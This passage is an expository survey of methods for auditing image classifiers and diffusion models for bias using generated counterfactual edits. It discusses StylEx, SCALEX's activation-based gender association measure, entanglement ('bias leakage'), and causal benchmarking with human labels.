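Makeup shouldn't affect whether someone is smiling, so S should be close to zero for a makeup edit. To keep smiles out of the makeup direction, the researchers fitted the boundary using the same proportion of smiling faces in the groups with and without makeup.

The smile detector still responded to edits of makeup, age and other attributes. Its classification sometimes changed even when the mouth looked almost identical, especially for faces near its decision threshold. On real photographs, it also wrongly detected a smile more often in unsmiling faces with heavy makeup (19.0%) than in those without (12.3%).

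According to Denton and colleagues, a large S may mean that the detector responds to makeup or to something else the edit changed. Their makeup edits also altered hair and sometimes added or removed a beard, so we can't identify the cause from the score alone.

*StylEx*, introduced in *Explaining in Style* (2021), doesn't require the auditor to name attributes in advance. It trains a StyleGAN2 together with an encoder for real photographs, and adds a loss that makes the classifier give each reconstruction the same output as the original. A search then finds the attributes that matter:

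1. Change each style value in many pictures and measure the average effect on the classifier.
2. Select the style value with the largest effect.
3. Set aside the pictures for which that change had a large effect, and repeat with the rest.

The next table shows how often changing up to ten style values reversed the classifier's decision, for generators trained with and without the classifier.

| Classifier | Ordinary StyleGAN2 training | Training with the classifier |
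|---|---|---|
| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Cats or dogs | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Retinal disease | 0.0% | 100% |

The ordinary generator produced only healthy retinas, so its images could not show which signs of disease the classifier used. An audit may therefore find no effect because the generator cannot produce the relevant features.

People could usually recognise the discovered attributes. Everyone asked to describe the top attribute for perceived age used the word "glasses". But reversing the classifier's decision doesn't prove that the visible change caused the reversal. The generator was trained to reproduce the classifier's output, so it might also add faint patterns that affect the classifier but that people don't notice.

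### SCALEX: associations inside a diffusion model

Zeng, Chen and Wong (2025), in *SCALEX*, audited the generator itself. They recorded the h-space activations of Stable Diffusion for a neutral prompt, such as one about a doctor, and for versions that specify a male or female doctor. If h₀, h_m and h_f are the activations and d is the cosine distance, their measure is

$$\Delta = d(h_f, h_0) - d(h_m, h_0)$$

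A positive Δ means the neutral prompt is closer to the male version. Activations normally depend on the denoising step, so the researchers used a variant of the model that predicts the finished picture in one step. *Decoding Diffusion* (Zeng, Chen and Wong, 2024), an earlier version of the work, explains that they compared only activations from the same starting noise.

They then checked Δ against pictures generated from the neutral prompts:

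| Profession | Δ, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Women in pictures | Δ, SDXL | Women in pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | −0.0003 | 58% | 0.011 | 60% |
| Chef | 0.014 | 12% | 0.019 | 3% |
| Doctor | 0.017 | 45% | 0.037 | 23% |
| Engineer | 0.039 | 2% | 0.043 | 7% |
| Pilot | 0.047 | 2% | 0.092 | 0% |

Across the ten professions tested, the published figures show a correlation of −0.86 between Δ and the share of women for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and −0.69 for SDXL. There are exceptions, such as doctors, who have a larger Δ than chefs even though the model generates far more women as doctors than as chefs.

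This check links the activations to the model's normal output, which an editing demonstration would not do. CLIP classified the people in the pictures, and its labels matched 96% of 1,800 manual ones, so CLIP's errors are unlikely to explain the correlation. Still, the correlation doesn't show that the model uses the difference between h_f and h_m to determine whether it draws a man or a woman. Zeng and colleagues also turned pictures of men into pictures of women by adding such a difference to the activations, which again shows that it can control the output.

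The prompts are a weak point because some of the listed "neutral" ones are gendered, including a lawyer at "his" desk and a teacher with "her" students. Adding "female" may also change the age, clothing or style that the model associates with a doctor. Zeng and colleagues treat consistent changes of this kind as part of the association, so Δ doesn't isolate gender.

### Keeping entanglement out of an audit

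Entanglement can make a fair classifier look biased. Suppose an edit that darkens the skin also shortens the hair in 40% of pictures, and that short hair raises a classifier's error rate by 10 percentage points. The edit then raises the error rate by 4 points even if skin colour has no effect. *Pinpoint Counterfactuals* (2024) calls this "bias leakage".

Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, criticised earlier audits for assuming that a generator can change one attribute at a time. They made each editing direction parallel to the boundaries of the other attributes, so that a step along it would not cross them, and then asked people to label the resulting pictures. They avoided classifier labels because a classifier's own biases could leak into the audit. Finally, they estimated the effect of each attribute with a regression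 on all the labels:

$$\text{error} = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j$$

Here x_j records whether attribute j is present, and β_j estimates its effect with the other attributes held constant. In the example, the regression would attribute the 4 points to hair length. The researchers used a logistic version of this formula because error rates must lie between 0 and 1.

Two gender classifiers were tested on unedited photographs of politicians and on edited faces. On the photographs, both made the most errors on dark-skinned women. On the edited faces, skin colour had no consistent effect on errors, but hair length, age and facial hair did. Hair length was correlated with skin colour in the photographs, which may explain the difference.

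This approach took about half a million human labels and can correct only for labeled attributes. Balakrishnan and colleagues found afterwards that they should perhaps have had earrings labeled too.

Other researchers try to prevent unwanted changes or discard the affected pictures. *Pinpoint Counterfactuals* restricts edits to part of the picture, which helps preserve clothing and background but is less suitable for attributes such as age. *CounterFace* (2024) checks each edited face for visible flaws, for the requested change and for changes to other attributes before using it to test face recognition. Its attribute checks are automatic, so they can miss a side effect if the checker has learned the same correlation as the generator. *Bias Analysis for Synthetic Face Detection* (2025) found significant attribute biases in detectors of generated faces, even after correcting for 250 comparisons.

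Sometimes it isn't obvious which changes are unwanted. Denton and colleagues consider it appropriate for an age edit to change hair colour, because hair turns grey with age. An auditor should allow this change when testing how a classifier treats older people, but hold hair colour fixed when testing whether it responds to wrinkles. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020) makes such choices explicit with a causal model that specifies which attributes affect which others. Using images generated from this model, the paper found that a classifier of attractiveness was biased with respect to pale skin but not necklaces.
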